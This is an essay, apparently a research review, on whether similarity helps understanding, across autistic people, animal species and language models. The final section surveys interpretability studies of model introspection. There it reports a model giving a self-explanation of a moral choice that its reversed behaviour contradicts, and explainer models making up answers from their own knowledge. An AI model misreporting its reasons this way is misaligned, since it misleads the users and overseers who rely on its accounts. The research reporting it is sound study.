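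A mismatch theory should also predict that people who resemble the autistic narrators will read them better. Cheang and colleagues tested this by giving the observers a questionnaire about autistic traits. Observers with high scores read the autistic narrators no better than the others did. This is weak evidence, because the high scorers averaged 28.9 out of 50, compared with about 35 among people diagnosed with autism, and the researchers didn't ask whether any of the observers were autistic.

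Some earlier experiments that Cheang and colleagues describe did include autistic observers. In one, people made animated triangles act out mental interactions such as coaxing or mocking, and others guessed what the triangles were doing. Non-autistic observers did better with animations by non-autistic people, but autistic observers did equally well with both. In another, non-autistic observers had more trouble recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people, and autistic observers had just as much trouble with those photographs. These results support half of Milton's idea, since non-autistic people struggled to read autistic people, but they don't show that autistic people read each other better than they read non-autistic people.

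Practice may again explain part of this. Autistic people are a small minority who spend most of their lives among non-autistic people, so they have many chances to learn how non-autistic people behave. There is some evidence that people predict the movements of their own kind better. The 2025 report by Crompton and colleagues cites research in which autistic observers predicted autistic people's actions more accurately than non-autistic people's, while non-autistic observers showed the opposite pattern. Autistic and non-autistic people tend to move differently, so observers may have used their own way of moving as a guide. That would fit simulation theory, although people born without arms can also predict arm movements.

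### Getting on well

Likeness seems to have a clearer effect on rapport, the feeling that an interaction is going smoothly and pleasantly. The 2020 study of rapport apparently used the same 72 participants who told the bear story. After three short tasks, they rated their partners out of 500. Non-autistic pairs reported the most rapport and mixed pairs the least, with autistic pairs in between. In a second experiment, autistic and non-autistic observers watched videos of nine pairs without knowing who was autistic. They also gave mixed pairs the lowest ratings, but gave autistic pairs the highest.

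In the 2025 replication, storytellers in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains, but autistic chains were within 3 points of mixed ones. The university's summary, Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), states that mixed pairs had lower rapport and that autistic people preferred learning from autistic people. The whole-chain averages support the first claim only in the comparison with non-autistic chains, and they don't establish the second.

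Autistic people could still prefer autistic partners even if the averages don't show it. In the 2020 study, autistic participants gave lower ratings overall. If that is partly because they use the scale cautiously, the non-autistic people in a mixed chain would raise its average. The mixed chain could then match an autistic chain even if every autistic person preferred autistic partners. Testing this would require directly comparing the ratings autistic people gave in the two types of chain.

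The researchers also told about two thirds of the participants whether the others in their chain were autistic. Across all types of chain, listeners who knew rated rapport about 20 points higher than those who didn't. For listeners, the gap between non-autistic and mixed chains was only slightly larger, at 22 points. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that telling people about a difference may improve rapport nearly as much as removing the difference.

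### The argument over the hypothesis

Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that the idea became popular before anyone had defined it properly. They think researchers confuse it with other concepts, and that the theory is weakly linked to its predictions and the predictions to the evidence. They advise against applying the research in settings such as clinics until this improves. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis*, reply that this warning is mistaken on both ethical and scientific grounds. They regard the hypothesis as an urgently needed alternative to unjust and fallacious ideas in mainstream autism research.

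Livingston and colleagues seem right about the evidence. Researchers have counted story recall, enjoyment and the recognition of emotions as tests of a single hypothesis, although a pair could do well on one and badly on the others. If nearly any difference between matched and mixed pairs can count in its favour, the hypothesis is hard to refute. But weak evidence for Milton's view doesn't make it safe to fall back on the older view that autistic people have a general deficit in communication. In both story experiments, autistic chains passed on about as much overall as non-autistic ones, which nobody who held the older view should have expected. A clinician can also seriously consider that she may be misreading an autistic patient without accepting that autistic people have special insight into each other.

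### Having been through it oneself

People often say that nobody can understand parenthood, grief or war without having been through it. Shared experience of this sort is a narrower kind of likeness than shared culture or neurotype, and it should matter most if we understand others by drawing on our own past.

Sara Hodges and colleagues tested whether shared experience helps people understand each other in *Giving Birth to Empathy* (2010). New mothers, pregnant women and women who had never been pregnant watched videos of other new mothers talking about their experience, and tried to infer what those mothers had been thinking. Shared experience was associated with greater concern for the women in the videos and a stronger impression of understanding, but with little or no improvement in accuracy.

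One reason may be that women without children already know a lot about new mothers. They have heard that babies keep people awake and that many mothers worry about doing something wrong, and these general beliefs may be enough to guess many of a speaker's thoughts. Another reason may be that experience can mislead. A woman who loved the first weeks with her baby may assume the speaker did too, and miss signs that the speaker was frightened. Simulation theorists expect egocentric errors like this one, and a childless observer has no memories of early motherhood to set aside.

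The experiment didn't test phenomenal knowledge, so it doesn't rule out that having a baby teaches a woman something about other mothers. If Nagel is right, the mothers may have understood something about the speakers that the other women didn't, even though both groups gave equally good answers. That could be part of what people mean when they say that only another parent understands, but it could also lead them to trust another parent's guesses about their thoughts too much.

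### Imagining and asking

People without a shared experience often try to make up for it by imagining themselves in the other person's place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley report 25 experiments on whether this works. They compared participants who were asked to take another person's perspective with participants who weren't, on tasks such as recognising emotions from faces, detecting lies and predicting a partner's preferences. Overall, taking the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate, though it sometimes made them more confident.

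A simulation theorist could reply that everyone was already simulating, so the instruction added nothing. That is possible, but trying harder to imagine other people's lives would still be unlikely to help anyone understand them better, since more effort won't correct wrong inputs to the simulation.

In the last experiment, some participants could talk with their partner about the relevant topics before predicting the partner's opinions. They did better than those who only imagined the partner's point of view. Eyal and colleagues call this getting perspective, as opposed to taking it. It isn't surprising that people can predict opinions they have heard, but participants in the other experiments had relied on imagination, which made some of them more confident without making them more accurate.

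Anyone can ask another person questions, but people don't tell everyone the same things. According to research cited in the 2020 study of rapport, autistic people disclose more about themselves to other autistic people. So similarity might improve understanding indirectly, by making people comfortable enough to talk. The story chains were unlikely to show this effect, because each pair spent only a few minutes together and the researchers chose what they talked about.

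## Do people read closely related species better?

Unlike a person, a macaque can't say whether someone has guessed its feelings correctly, so researchers who test how well people read animals need another way to decide which answers are right. They may look at what satisfied the animal, measure its stress hormones, infer its feelings from the situation, or ask people who know the species. All of these methods can go wrong, so participants sometimes score low because the researchers misread the animal.

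If common descent helps, people should read chimpanzees better than monkeys, and monkeys better than frogs. Sober's argument suggests the same, because our own case is usually weaker evidence about a more distant relative. But most people are much more familiar with some animals than others, so a fair test would have to hold familiarity constant.

### Ape gestures

*Primate origins of discourse-managing gestures* points out that human researchers can't consult their intuitions about what an ape's gesture means, and can only observe when apes use it. Researchers work out the meaning from what makes the animal stop gesturing. If a chimpanzee keeps scratching itself loudly until another chimpanzee grooms it, for example, it was probably asking to be groomed.

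Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, tested whether untrained people understand these gestures anyway. They analysed answers from 5,656 people who had never worked with primates. Each person watched 20 short videos of chimpanzees and bonobos making ten common gestures, and chose the meaning of each from four options. The videos showed nothing that happened before or after the gesture. People got 52.1 percent right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Those who also read one line about the context got 57.3 percent right, though in the main analysis this improvement fell just short of statistical significance. People did better than guessing on every gesture except shaking an object, which can mean "Let's have sex", "Groom me" or "Move away".

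Graham and Hobaiter suggest that people may still understand gestures that our last common ancestor with chimpanzees and bonobos used 6 to 7 million years ago. They note that children too young to talk use more than 50 of the gestures that apes use, which fits this idea. But they say people might instead work out the meanings through general intelligence, since apes have bodies and social goals like ours. Some gestures may also resemble the action the ape wants. For instance, chimpanzees push each other to ask for a change of position, and people could understand a push without having inherited its meaning.

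The experiment included no distantly related species, so it didn't test whether people are less accurate with more distant relatives. Researchers hadn't yet established what the same gestures mean even in gorillas and orangutans.

### Calls from frogs to elephants

In *Humans recognize emotional arousal in vocalizations across all classes of terrestrial vertebrates*, Filippi, Congdon and colleagues (2017) compared a much wider range of animals. They played pairs of calls to 75 native speakers of English, German or Mandarin. Both calls in a pair came from the same animal, and listeners said which expressed more arousal, meaning excitement or agitation of any sort. Listeners who guessed would have been right half the time.

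| Caller | Years since its last common ancestor with people | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | none | 95 percent |
| Barbary macaque | 25 million | 60 percent |
| Domestic pig | 95 million | 68 percent |
| Giant panda | 95 million | 94 percent |
| African bush elephant | 105 million | 88 percent |
| American alligator | 300 million | 87 percent |
| Black-capped chickadee | 300 million | 85 percent |
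| Common raven | 300 million | 62 percent |
| Hourglass treefrog | 370 million | 90 percent |

Listeners did better than chance with every species, but their scores didn't fall with more distant relatives. The closest nonhuman relative on the list had the lowest score.

This doesn't rule out an effect of relatedness, because the recordings came from very different situations. The frogs were competing for mates, the macaques were calling after a disturbance, and the human speakers were acting sad or angry in Tamil, which none of the listeners understood. If the two frog calls in a pair differed more in arousal than the two macaque calls did, the frogs would have been easier for anyone to judge. Filippi and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. People can judge arousal in at least some macaque calls. Schwartz and Gouzoules (2022), in *Humans read emotional arousal in monkey vocalizations*,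 used stress hormones to decide which of two coos by young rhesus macaques expressed more arousal, and listeners with no experience of the species did better than chance at picking it out.

Filippi and colleagues think the ability may depend on a very old common inheritance. Darwin suggested that when early air-breathing animals were excited, their muscles contracted and forced out sounds, which natural selection later turned into signals. Listeners in the experiment relied mainly on a call's pitch and how much of its energy was at high frequencies. If the link between excitement and these features has hardly changed since the first land vertebrates, a frog could be as easy to read as a monkey. Common descent would then explain people's success without making closer relatives easier to read.

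But listeners may not have inherited anything that helps specifically with frogs. Someone who has noticed that people's voices rise in pitch when they are excited can apply the same rule to a frog, and so could an extraterrestrial with a device for measuring pitch. Birds make their calls with the syrinx, which the other animals in the table lack, so the sounds may be alike partly because tension affects any vocal organ in similar ways.

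### Chimpanzees, bonobos and tree shrews

Judging distress by pitch can mislead people about their closest relatives. Bonobo calls can be up to an octave higher than chimpanzee calls, and in one experiment people overestimated how distressed bonobo infants were. In *Crocodile perception of distress in hominid baby cries*, Julie Thévenet and colleagues (2023) played the cries of human, chimpanzee and bonobo babies to Nile crocodiles. The crocodiles, which may have been looking for food, reacted less to pitch than people did and more to features that are better signs of distress.

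Bonobos and chimpanzees are equally related to us, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of relatedness from that of similar sound. Debracque, Slocombe and colleagues (*Humans recognize affective cues in primate vocalizations*, 2023) asked 68 people to classify calls by humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and rhesus macaques as threatening, distressed or friendly. People did better than chance (one in three) with all three types of chimpanzee call, but with none of the macaque calls. With bonobos, they recognised distress and friendliness but not threats.

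The poor results with macaques are some of the best evidence for a gradient, but relatedness can't explain why people recognised chimpanzee threats and not bonobo ones. In an easier task, where listeners judged only whether a call expressed a particular emotion, they did better with macaque threats than with bonobo threats. Debracque and colleagues found no clear support for either relatedness or acoustic similarity as the main cause. They also didn't separate the effect of familiarity, and many people have probably heard a chimpanzee on television but never a bonobo.

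In *The Voice of Emotion across Species*, Scheumann and colleagues (2014) played the calls of human infants, chimpanzees, dogs and tree shrews to 28 men. How well the men read the animals' calls depended more on the type of call and the listener's familiarity with the species than on how closely the species is related to us. They read dogs better than tree shrews, although tree shrews are our closer relatives. *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception* likewise reports that familiarity and domestication help. Pigs and wild boars are equally related to us, so relatedness can't explain any advantage with domestic animals.

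### Mistaking a threat for a kiss

Faces may be harder to read than voices because the same movement can mean different things in different species. A macaque that draws back its lips and shows its teeth is usually frightened or submissive, though it looks as if it is smiling. A macaque that stares, raises its eyebrows and pushes its lips into a round shape is threatening. Laëtitia Maréchal often heard tourists in Morocco say that a monkey making this face was blowing them a kiss. They tended to return the kiss, and the monkey then generally attacked them or left.

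In *Experience-based human perception of facial expressions in Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)*, Maréchal, Levy and colleagues (2017) tested 124 people on 16 photographs. One group had little or no experience of macaques. A second was just as inexperienced but studied six labelled photographs first. The third had worked with macaques for at least two months. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

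| Macaque's expression | Inexperienced | After six labelled photographs | Experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 39 | 48 | 78 |
| Distressed | 24 | 39 | 47 |
| Friendly | 23 | 33 | 36 |
| Neutral | 60 | 79 | 85 |

Random clicking would have been right about 25 percent of the time, not 50 percent as stated in the paper. Participants chose from eight options, and two counted as correct for every expression except the neutral one. Inexperienced people did no better than 25 percent with distressed and friendly faces, although our last common ancestor with macaques lived only 25 million years ago. They called distressed faces friendly 22 percent of the time, as we would expect if they saw a smile, but called them aggressive 40 percent of the time. People seem to have had several wrong ideas about what bared teeth mean.

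The experienced group did far better with aggression, where a mistake can lead to a bite. But they had chosen to work with macaques and might already have been unusually good at reading them. The training with labelled photographs is better evidence that learning helps, because the researchers randomly assigned inexperienced people to the two conditions. Those who studied the photographs became significantly better at recognizing distressed and neutral faces, but not aggressive or friendly ones.

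Even the experienced group, who work with macaques, called friendly faces distressed 53 percent of the time. When they disagree with the official answer this often, the test itself may be at fault, since a photograph can't show the chewing movements and lip-smacking that are part of the friendly expression.

### The dog and the vacuum cleaner

People have much more practice with dogs. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) describes two experiments in which Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne studied how people judge a dog's mood. They filmed a dog in situations they thought he would like, such as being offered a treat, and in others they thought he wouldn't, such as seeing a vacuum cleaner. BBC Science Focus' *Think you understand your dog?* reports 383 and 485 participants.

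In one experiment, people rated the dog's mood with and without the background visible. According to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*, when they could see only the dog, their ratings didn't differ between good and bad situations, and having more experience with dogs didn't help. In the other experiment, the researchers edited the videos to put the dog's reaction into the wrong scene. People said he was agitated when he appeared to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, but happy and calm when the same reaction appeared to be to his leash.

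Molinaro concludes that people don't look at what the dog is doing. The second experiment does show that the scene can override the dog's behaviour, but relying on the scene is usually sensible, since a dog about to go for a walk probably is happy. Molinaro and Wynne themselves used the situation to decide which videos showed a happy dog. If this dog didn't mind the vacuum cleaner, viewers had less unhappiness to detect. They also filmed only one dog, who may have been hard to read.

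People can read dogs' faces better when they try. In *An adapted qualitative behavioural assessment of dogs facial expressions*, Wilson, Correia-Caeiro and Mills (2025) asked people to concentrate on dogs' faces in videos. The participants rated frightened dogs higher on fear and frustrated dogs higher on frustration. Maréchal and colleagues cite research in which professional trainers read dogs' behaviour better than ordinary owners did. Living with an animal may teach people less than training does, because an owner who misreads her dog often doesn't find out.

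### Dogs and chimpanzees reading people

A shared way of life may also help animals understand us. In *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (2002), Brian Hare and colleagues hid food in one of two containers and gave a clue to its location, for example by looking and pointing at the right one. Dogs used these clues better than chimpanzees, even though our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly 90 million years after they split from those of dogs. Puppies that had spent little time with people also did well, but wolves raised by people did not. Hare and colleagues concluded that domestication had given dogs a special ability to read human signals.

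Clive Wynne was among those who disagreed. He, Monique Udell and Nicole Dorey reported in 2008 that hand-raised wolves followed pointing at least as well as pet dogs, and that shelter dogs did badly. This suggested that upbringing mattered more than domestication. But when Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared dog and wolf puppies in 2021, the dogs did better even though the wolves had spent more time with people. Both domestication and upbringing probably contribute.

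The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar problem. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that researchers have often compared pet dogs with apes that grew up in institutions, and attributed the difference to species. Apes raised by people in a rich social environment tend to understand pointing better, so the 2002 result doesn't show that chimpanzees can't learn what dogs learn.

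Close kinship plays little part in any of these explanations for the dogs' success. Domestication and a common home are shared histories, so they count as shared origins in a broad sense, but they connect dogs to people differently than descent does. Following a pointing hand is also a limited sort of understanding, since a dog could learn that hands indicate food without having any idea what the person is thinking.

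### The same behaviour with a different understanding

Daniel Povinelli has made this point about chimpanzees. In experiments he and Timothy Eddy published in 1996, young chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. When one person had her back turned, they begged from the one facing them. But when one had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket on her shoulder, they at first begged from both about equally. They also failed to distinguish a blindfold over the eyes from one over the mouth. Someone who had only watched them beg in the usual way would have assumed they understood that people see with their eyes.

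Povinelli thinks people and chimpanzees inherited many of the same social behaviours, such as begging and following another's gaze, from an ancestor that couldn't think about minds. People later evolved the ability to explain those behaviours by what others see and believe, but the behaviours themselves hardly changed. So when a chimpanzee acts like us, we may attribute to it an understanding that only we have. Sober points out that parsimony alone can't settle whether chimpanzees share that understanding.

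Other researchers replied that begging from helpful humans was an unnatural test, because chimpanzees usually compete for food. In 2000 Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one compete for two pieces of food, one of them visible only to the low-ranking animal. The low-ranking chimpanzees preferred that piece. Povinelli could answer that they had learned to avoid food in front of a dominant animal. This explanation fits the later experiment with the see-through barrier less well, because the apes' expectations there depended on their own experience.

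Chimpanzees therefore probably understand something about seeing, though perhaps less than we do. But the best reply to Povinelli came from new experiments, not from the family resemblance he distrusted. Waldberg quotes Kristin Andrews's view that everyday psychology is "the starting point, but not the end point" of such research. That seems right, since we can use a feeling of recognition to decide what to test, but not to establish the result.

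### The octopus

Research on octopuses suggests that understanding another species does not require close kinship. Octopuses are only very distantly related to us, but experiments have shown things about how they control their arms that nobody could have discovered by imagining having eight arms. More than half of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms. German Sumbre and colleagues found in 2001 that an arm cut off from the brain could still extend in the normal way when they stimulated its nerves. The brain can also use sight to direct an arm. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed in 2011 that octopuses could learn to guide an arm through a maze to a target that they could see but not smell or taste from a distance.

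Robyn Crook went further in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (2021). She let octopuses explore chambers with different wall patterns, then injected acid into an arm and confined each animal to the chamber it had preferred. Afterwards the octopuses avoided that chamber, while those injected with harmless salt water did not. Octopuses injected with acid also came to prefer a chamber where she had numbed the injury with a local anaesthetic, but uninjured ones did not. A simple reflex can't explain this, because the octopuses remembered where they had been and changed their choices.

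Crook adapted her method from research on pain in mammals, so what we know about ourselves and our relatives helped her decide what to look for. An extraterrestrial that had never felt pain might not have thought of the experiment, though it could have understood the results.

It is unclear whether the injury feels like anything to an octopus, for the reasons Block gives about creatures with unfamiliar brains. Philosophers also disagree about whether any such experience would belong to a single subject or whether the arms might have some experience of their own. Even ordinary behaviour can be hard to interpret. *In the line of fire* (Peter Godfrey-Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes wild octopuses throwing silt and shells, some of which hit their neighbours. The researchers suspect that some of the throws were aimed. We would naturally suspect the same of a person, but the octopus may only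 have been clearing out its den.

### Relatedness, familiarity and experiment

Familiarity explains more of people's measured accuracy than relatedness does. Experienced observers recognised macaque aggression about twice as often as inexperienced ones, and nobody has found as clear an effect of relatedness among animals that people know equally well. But the dog experiments suggest that familiarity helps much less when people don't get reliable feedback on their mistakes.

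Experiments probably matter most for understanding another species, because they show what its behavior means. Researchers had to work out what ape gestures meant before they could test whether anyone else understood them. They have also learned more about octopus pain from careful experiments than most owners could learn about a dog's mood just by living with it.

People may still find closely related species easier to learn to read. Experimenters could test this with people who had never heard a macaque, a tree shrew or a treefrog, giving them equal practice with each animal's calls. In each trial, people would hear two calls from the same species, judge which came from the more aroused animal, and be told whether their answer matched stress hormone measurements. If the pairs differed equally in arousal across species and people learned to read the macaque fastest, that would be much better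 evidence for the value of common descent than any study so far.

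## Do language models explain themselves and their relatives better than other models do?

With language models, researchers can separate the effect of kinship from that of familiarity, which is hard to do with animals. They can give two models the same evidence about a target model and choose how closely each is related to it. The observer might be a copy of the target, which isn't possible with people, or it might be an earlier version, a larger model from the same company or a model from a rival.

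Researchers can also check the answers directly. To find out whether a hint changed a model's answer, they delete the hint and run the model again. Nobody could check the autistic narrators' ratings of their own feelings this way.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Felix Binder and colleagues developed the standard test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They recorded how one model, A, responded to many prompts, then trained A to answer questions about its responses without writing them first. One such question is whether A's reply to a prompt would favour the short-term or the long-term option. The researchers trained a second model, B, on the same records of A's behaviour. Both models then predicted how A would respond to new prompts.

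If both models rely only on the records, B should predict A as well as A predicts itself, or better if B is more capable. If A does better, it may have information about itself that the records don't contain, which would be privileged access. But A might just be better at prediction, so researchers repeat the test with B as the target. If each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, general ability can't explain both results.

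Binder and colleagues found that models did predict themselves better on simple tasks. They couldn't get the same result on more complex ones.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that A could succeed by self-simulation, working out internally what it would reply and then identifying the property in question from that reply. This is the ideal case of mental simulation, because A runs the exact process it has to predict. Self-simulation would give A information that B can't get from the records, without A having to observe its own thoughts.

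If A succeeds that way, a close relative of A should do almost as well, because nearly the same process should produce nearly the same reply. To test this, researchers need observers that vary in how closely they are related to the target.

### Putting activations into words

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) compared several such observers. The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion adjustable numbers. The researchers trained other models, and a copy of the target, to describe the target's activations in words.

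1. They started with features, which are patterns that other researchers had found in the target's activations. Each feature tends to be strong when the text has some particular property. If one is strong at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". A public library called Neuronpedia supplied a description of each feature.
2. They inserted a feature into the explainer model as though it were a word, asked what it meant, and trained the explainer to give the library's description.
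3. They tested the explainers on new features, and also on full activations, which contain everything the target has computed at one point in a text. None of the explainers had trained on full activations.
4. To score a description of a full activation, another model used it to guess how closely the target's activations at each word of a passage would match the one described. The score is the correlation between these guesses and the real values, multiplied by 100.

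For new features, another model scored how closely each description matched the library's, also on a scale up to 100. The similarity column below shows how similar each explainer's activations are to the target's on the same text.

| Explainer | Relation to the target | Similarity of activations | New features | Full activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | the target itself | identical before training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
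| Llama-3-8B | earlier version | 97 percent | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | the target with further training as an assistant | 85 percent | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | larger model from the same family | 21 percent | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | the same larger model | not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | model from another company | 0.1 percent | 70.3 | 21.1 |

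Being similar to the target model seems to matter much more than being the target itself. On full activations, the scores of the target and its earlier version differed by only 0.4 points, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. The earlier version had nearly all of the target's advantage over Qwen3-8B. The target may still have a slight edge, since a second copy that Li and colleagues trained by a method needing fewer computing resources scored 50.6.

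A smaller experiment with Google's Gemma models supports this. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, a close relative explained it better than it explained itself. The relative, a version with further training to follow instructions, scored 57.1 on new features, while Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Li and colleagues think the extra training gave the relative useful skills that outweighed a slight loss of likeness.

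Strictly speaking, no model in these experiments explained itself. Training changes the explainer's adjustable numbers but not the target's, so by the end of training even the copy of Llama-3.1-8B was only a very close relative of the target.

### How closely the Llama models are related

The result depends on what sort of relative Llama-3-8B is. According to Li and colleagues, it has the same design as Llama-3.1-8B and a very similar training history, with more than 15 trillion words and word fragments. Llama-3.1-8B had additional training on longer texts and more languages, which they call "continual pre-training". The term suggests that Meta kept training the older network.

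The activations fit that account. Two networks that start from different random numbers usually arrange their activations differently, even if they learn the same things. A direct comparison between them should find almost no similarity, as it did with Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B probably couldn't reach 97 percent unless it and the target had a common start. It is therefore more like an earlier version of the target than a separately trained relative, and its success doesn't show that more distant relatives would do as well.

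Llama-3.1-70B is less closely related to the target. It has much the same design and training history, but it is far larger, so it can't be a continuation of the same network. Without help, it did worse on full activations than the model from another company. Similar design and training were apparently not enough to let one model interpret the other's activations.

Before training the larger model as an explainer, Li and colleagues fitted a simple mathematical translation that turned the target's activations for a text into approximations of the larger model's own activations for that text. This alignment raised the larger model's score from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of its difficulty had therefore come from the unfamiliar format of the target's activations. The format may also explain some of the remaining gap, since a simple translation can't capture everything. Li and colleagues didn't report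 results for an aligned version of Qwen3-8B, so we don't know how much of its gap a translation would close.

### What the unrelated model learned

Qwen3-8B did fairly well on new features, scoring only about 6 points below the target, but it fell far behind on full activations. There it scored below even a very crude method, which copies the description of the most similar feature in the training set and scored 38.9. A copy of the target with no training as an explainer scored 43.3, although the researchers gave it five attempts at each activation and counted the best.

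This suggests that Qwen3-8B learned to describe the kind of input it was trained on, but did not learn to read the target's activations in general. The target could partly read them before any training. The target also learned faster. With less than 1 percent of the training features, it reached 89 percent of its final score on full activations, while Qwen3-8B reached 46 percent of its own much lower final score.

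### Predicting the effect of a change

Li and colleagues also asked models to predict the effects of interfering with the target. In one task, the target had to complete a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a few countries. The researchers replaced some of its activations with activations from the same sentence about Rome. The explainer had to say whether the target's answer would change, and what it would be.

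In another task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict what the target would have answered without the hint. It saw the question and the hint but not the target's activations, so the task tested behaviour only. The table gives the percentage of predictions that got both the change and the answer right.

| Task | Target | Target's predictions about itself | Other model's predictions |
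| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Replaced activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Each model predicted itself better than other models did, so differences in capability can't be the whole explanation. But neither task included a close relative, so the results don't show whether the advantage comes from being similar to the predicted model or from being that same model.

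The advantage with replaced activations may also have little to do with reading them. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B without the replacement activation, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, which was still higher than Llama-3.1-8B's score with the activation. Qwen3-8B must have got most of its accuracy from the text of the question and from what it had learned or could work out about its own answers. Self-simulation would explain this well, since the answers were so short.

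### Shared knowledge can look like insight

An explainer can also produce a good explanation by using its own knowledge rather than information it found in the target. Suppose the target reads a sentence about the United States, and we ask another model to look at the target's activations and name the country's currency. The explainer might recognise the country and answer "the dollar" because it already knows the currency. We would not learn whether the target knew it too.

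A separate group, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with six kinds of question, including some about currencies and athletes. An explainer trained to read activations from another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 64 percent right on average. A copy given only the original text also got 64 percent. With another model, Ministral, the copy given only the text did better, at 68 percent against 61.

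They also created cases in which the explainer had knowledge that the target lacked. The explainer then tended to make up answers from its own knowledge, an error much like the curse of knowledge in people. This error is hard to detect among similar minds because the answer is usually right anyway.

The same researchers found that explaining across model families mostly failed. With a single layer of Llama's activations, a Llama explainer answered between 41 and 84 percent of questions correctly, depending on the topic. Ministral got between 0 and 20 percent, even after training on Llama's activations. The Llama explainer's advantage is very large, but it doesn't show that the explainer learned anything about the target model beyond what text the target had read, since the text alone was enough to answer the questions.

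This worry also applies to the scores on full activations. An explainer that can work out which word an activation came from might describe the activation fairly well without finding out anything else about how the target processed that word.

### Explanations that help someone else predict

Most users never see a model's activations, so it is more useful for them to know whether they can trust its explanations of its own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), using only the models' behaviour. They asked 18 models to make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Another model then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

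They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raised accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, the gain would be 20 percent, because it removed a fifth of the errors. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

The models' own explanations also helped more than those from outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some self-knowledge that an outside explainer can't replace.

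The result is important, but it doesn't establish privileged access in the sense Binder's test requires. The outside models gave the same answer as the target to one question, but they hadn't trained on its answers to others. Suppose the target diagnoses heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, and a stronger model makes the same diagnosis because of chest pain. The stronger model may explain its own reasons perfectly and still mislead anyone trying to predict the target. If it had trained on the target's diagnoses of a thousand other patients, it might have learned how much the target relied on age.

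Models' explanations of their own choices can also be badly wrong. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five models making predictions to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

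### When the outsider trains on the same evidence

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave the outsider the evidence it lacked in that comparison. They too studied only behaviour, searching models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for anything surprising and then editing the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

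They turned thousands of these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a certain edit would change a model's behaviour. Then they ran Binder's test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With each model in turn as the target, they trained both on the same 23,944 questions about the target. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. All four trained predictors approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had seen only the conversation and the question.

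This conflicts with the results from the hint task, which used the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile. They point out that Binder and colleagues found no advantage when they tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on hints. They also suggest that their own questions may be so varied that both models were still learning the target's general habits, so any private information wasn't helping yet.

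Another possibility is that self-simulation works only when the behaviour is simple. In the hint task, the model had to work out a single letter. To predict the effect of renaming the parameters, it would have to simulate two long replies and estimate how often each would contain the mistake. This would also fit the models' failure on more complex tasks in Binder's study, but it wouldn't obviously explain the missing advantage with hints. A good test would use the same two models and gradually lengthen the replies they had to predict.

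### A shared format

Singh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of the results with activations. A model can use its own activations directly because they are already in the format it computes with, while another model has to learn to translate them. They argue that a model's advantage in explaining itself therefore follows from how models are built and is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. They are interpreting other people's experiments, not reporting a new comparison between models that explain themselves and models that explain others.

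The argument fits the evidence well. It accounts for the success of the earlier Llama, which has almost the same format, and for the improvement after alignment. It also suggests why the advantage is less consistent when researchers test only behaviour. All language models share text as a format, so an outsider can read a transcript without translation. But the argument doesn't explain why models did better when explaining themselves in the hint task, where neither explainer was given any activations.

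An advantage that comes from a shared format can still be valuable. A copy of a model may be the best starting point for explaining what that model's activations represent, whether or not the copy has anything like self-awareness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI, notes that explainer models usually begin as copies of the target because this tends to work better than starting from another model.

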